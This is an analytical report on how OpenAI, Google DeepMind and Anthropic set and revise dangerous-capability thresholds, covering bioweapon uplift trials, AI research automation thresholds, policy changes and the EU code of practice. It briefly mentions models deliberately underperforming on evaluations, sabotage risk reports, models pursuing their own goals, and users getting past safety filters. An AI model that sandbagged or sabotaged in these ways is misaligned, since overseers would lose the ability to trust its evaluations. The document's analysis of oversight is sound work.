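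OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels for each, based on how a model could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level could make existing routes to such harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for new legal requirements in California and the EU, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026).

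Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for one of the cyber levels, though Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached that level.

The companies set very different thresholds for similar dangers. Anthropic's research threshold can be met if AI doubles the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either an AI agent better than human research scientists or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the speed of a company's research, the company could be over Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold speedup.

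### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed release if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the policy required ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment showing that they were enough.

The threshold was significant help with weapons for people with basic technical training. In one test, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The control group averaged 25% on the graders' rubric, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53.

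Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement would mean a substantial increase in risk, and that an improvement of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk fairly limited. It also considered a plan scoring above 80% enough for substantial uplift, and one scoring below 50% to be missing many key steps. Opus 4 scored between 50% and 80%, and its improvement was below 2.8-fold. A company that wanted to skip the safeguards could have cited the improvement figure.

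But the groups were small, and the averages for Opus 4 and the control group each had a margin of 13 points either way. The ratio could therefore be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Both extremes are unlikely, but the data could not establish that the true ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it added the safeguards as a precaution, without deciding that the model had crossed it. It released Sonnet 4 under the lower standard.

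Later models removed the doubt about known weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make them. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model still could not replace the experts needed for new weapons. Anthropic also missed a fault in its protections for a long time. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous exchanges.

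### ChatGPT agent and the "High" biology rating

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI similarly decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. A model meets the High threshold if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but was taking a precautionary approach.

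By then, test scores were no longer much use for ruling out the danger. In April 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test had compared models with virologists on 322 questions about laboratory problems. The virologists, who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Such a model may still be of little help to a novice, but nobody can use its score to argue that it lacks the knowledge.

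OpenAI had prepared for the decision publicly by announcing its planned response before the result. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025, as its models approached the biology threshold, the company described the additional testing and security it was planning.

### Why biology trials and benchmarks disagree

Both companies had to judge how much a model helps a novice. Researchers can measure this more directly by giving a model to one group and only the internet to another. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, with 153 novices, found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a large benefit on eight sets of tasks that people could do at a computer.

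| Trial | What participants did | Result with a model compared with internet only | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Wrote a plan to acquire a weapon | 2.53 times the score | Wide; small groups |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | Solved biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Worked in a laboratory for eight weeks | 0.8 times the completion rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |

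The models helped most with tasks whose answers were text. In the laboratory, a novice also has to keep cells alive and avoid contaminating them, which takes more than a correct explanation. The laboratory trial still found hints of a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

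A model can help people with one step of a procedure but barely change how many complete the whole procedure. Suppose a procedure has three steps and a novice has a 40% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If a model raises the chance at one step to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises to 8%. In a trial with 76 people in each group, that is about five completions without the model and six with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

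Benchmark scores can also overstate what a novice gets from a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. A trial with novices can therefore understate what a more skilled user would get.

For a threshold about novices making a weapon, a laboratory trial is the closest of these tests to the real danger. Its main disadvantage is that it is slow. By the time the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues appeared, companies had released stronger models than the ones it tested. Trials of written plans are faster and can be part of a release decision. Anthropic included two uplift trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario.

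### When the rule-out tests for AI research ran out

Anthropic's 2025 policy also set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. To rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached it, Anthropic used a staff survey, hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and two collections of AI research problems, such as training a language model or writing a compiler.

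For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lost most of its test evidence that the model was below the threshold. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post, reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on one task when run with experimental software. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. The test could therefore no longer show that the model was below the threshold. Passing it also did not show that the model could replace a researcher, who must also choose problems and notice when a result is wrong.

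On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing safeguards, but thought the system for deciding this had broken down.

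METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report and found that its survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported that the model was automating research in a key field.

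The size of the sample matters even if every answer is right. Suppose 15 randomly chosen researchers all say that a model can't replace a junior colleague. Up to 18% of all the researchers could still disagree, by the formula for repeated failures. The employees who were actually surveyed also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

Anthropic's other response was better because the company did much of what the AI R&D-4 threshold required without first settling whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Under that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that a model pursues its own goals. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

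Outside testers had the same difficulty with later models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. On 23 September, METR judged that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had not yet released, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, again with stated uncertainty. These judgements come from experts with good access, but they depend much more on the developer's information than METR's own tests do.

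### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the threshold about entry-level researchers. In the current version, a model reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects that the pace of AI progress has doubled or will double, plausibly in large part because of automation, and that this is likely to lead to even faster progress.

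Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing and a threefold improvement in algorithms, the combined gain is 9-fold. Two such years bring 9², or 81-fold, so progress has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. With a speedup by a factor of f, the gain in a year is

9^f.

The first wording of the threshold could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, a reading that version 3.1 ruled out in April. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the reason for the change: because of diminishing returns, a productivity gain of about fourfold would not double the pace of progress. The distinction is sound, but on the other reading a fourfold gain would have been far over the threshold.

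On 8 July Anthropic changed the definition again. It would no longer count the threshold as met if AI tools greatly sped up research but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed, because other factors might keep offsetting the gain. The next risk report, which described the situation as of 15 July, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. In the example above, that factor gives a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the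 threshold.

Nobody can measure progress accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's separate estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Outsiders could not check the calculation either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

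On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus for investors. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said the model had probably not met the threshold. The statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the trend. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz still objected to the card's treatment of the subject, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

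Deciding based on expectations makes sense for a threshold like this, because data on faster progress are available only after the research is done. In doing so, Anthropic also gave up the easier option of waiting for certainty. But the company hasn't published the forecasts, so readers know little about the reasons for its decision.

Anthropic does not have to stop development when a model meets the threshold. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over every competitor and lacks a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, to run ambitious security projects, and to examine its models' behaviour systematically. It also wanted its internal search for ways around its safeguards to outperform outside bounty hunters, and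 completed that goal in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Outside reviewers must examine any risk report on such models that has important redactions.

### OpenAI and Astra's cyber capabilities

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

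OpenAI had rated earlier models High, so the new assessment added duties that apply during development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organizations. It responded faster and more publicly than Anthropic had with its notice to investors, and it did so before the release. However, OpenAI published no scores with the announcement, so readers could not tell how close the model was to the Critical level.

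### What the companies changed, and when

The table lists the most important changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made to their commitments.

| Change | Developer's reason | Main objection | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024: a general argument replaces fixed tests and a sixfold safety buffer; tests every six months instead of three | Fixed tests go out of date, and short intervals led to rushed work | Outsiders lose a pass mark they can check | After Anthropic had missed some of the old requirements |
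| Anthropic, March 2025: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities don't come in neat levels | Tests written later can be fitted to the model | Seven weeks before the first ASL-3 release |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion removed from the framework | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm | Extreme persuasion could do severe harm | Before any model reached High for persuasion |
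| OpenAI, April 2025: safeguards may be relaxed if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The overall risk would have changed | The least careful company could set the standard | Before any such case |
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal the model, and theft is not the main danger | The standard fell just before it applied | Eight days before the first ASL-3 release |
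| Anthropic, February 2026: no promise to hold back alone | A lone pause could leave less careful companies in front | The promise disappears as it starts to matter | Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination |
| Anthropic, July 2026: steady overall progress does not meet the research threshold | The threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement | The definition became narrower as the evidence became closer | One week before the date the next report covered |

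Anthropic did well to publish a list of its own shortfalls with the October 2024 change, including tests finished three days late, tests without basic elicitation techniques, and tests that could not establish the sixfold buffer. Most of these were minor. But the company also loosened the rules it had failed to meet, and readers have only its word that the longer interval produces better tests.

The March 2025 change was less transparent. The note on Anthropic's website lists the new thresholds and a new promise to review them, but the promise that Anthropic dropped appears only in the changelog at the end of the policy. Anthropic listed the May 2025 change in both places and gave a reason, but it made the change eight days before releasing Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before it had to meet it. The reason may be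 good, since ASL-3 was mainly about large numbers of users getting past the filters, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it a year earlier.

When OpenAI announced its April 2025 revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised that if it relaxed its requirements in response to a rival, it would say so publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure and the attention to misbehaviour by models used inside the company. But the post concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument for dropping persuasion from the framework unconvincing. OpenAI's earlier Critical level for persuasion described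 a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which could plausibly lead to severe harm.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy was the largest retreat. In 2024 the company had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now says it cannot guarantee this if competitors go ahead, and it explained the change openly. GovAI considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. That is a fair defence of the announcement, but the new policy is still weaker than the old one, and GovAI's argument suggests that the old promise was less reliable than it looked.

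Google DeepMind's changes have had less effect on known decisions. The company published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The latest adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas and a section on governance. According to the critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it was the only version without a press release, although the company added a paragraph about it to its September 2025 announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). The critique considers the new levels an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

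### What the EU code requires of evaluations

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, limits some of this freedom. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four areas, so OpenAI again assesses manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category it dropped in 2025.

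For each of these risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. Its evaluations have to meet several requirements:

- The results must be reproducible and must hold outside the test environment.
- Elicitation must match what likely attackers could do and reduce the chance that a model underperforms deliberately.
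- Some tests must be open-ended, to find abilities nobody was looking for.
- Evaluators need enough time, computing power and access, including to versions of the model without safeguards where appropriate.
- Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

The last requirement is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which requires a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the research threshold. A survey of 16 employees would be hard to defend as the main evidence under these rules. But the code does not prescribe tests or pass marks, so companies still set their own thresholds. They can also change them if they record how and why in a changelog and send the new version to the EU's AI Office. The code does not require a minimum wait between changing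 a threshold and releasing a model the change affects.
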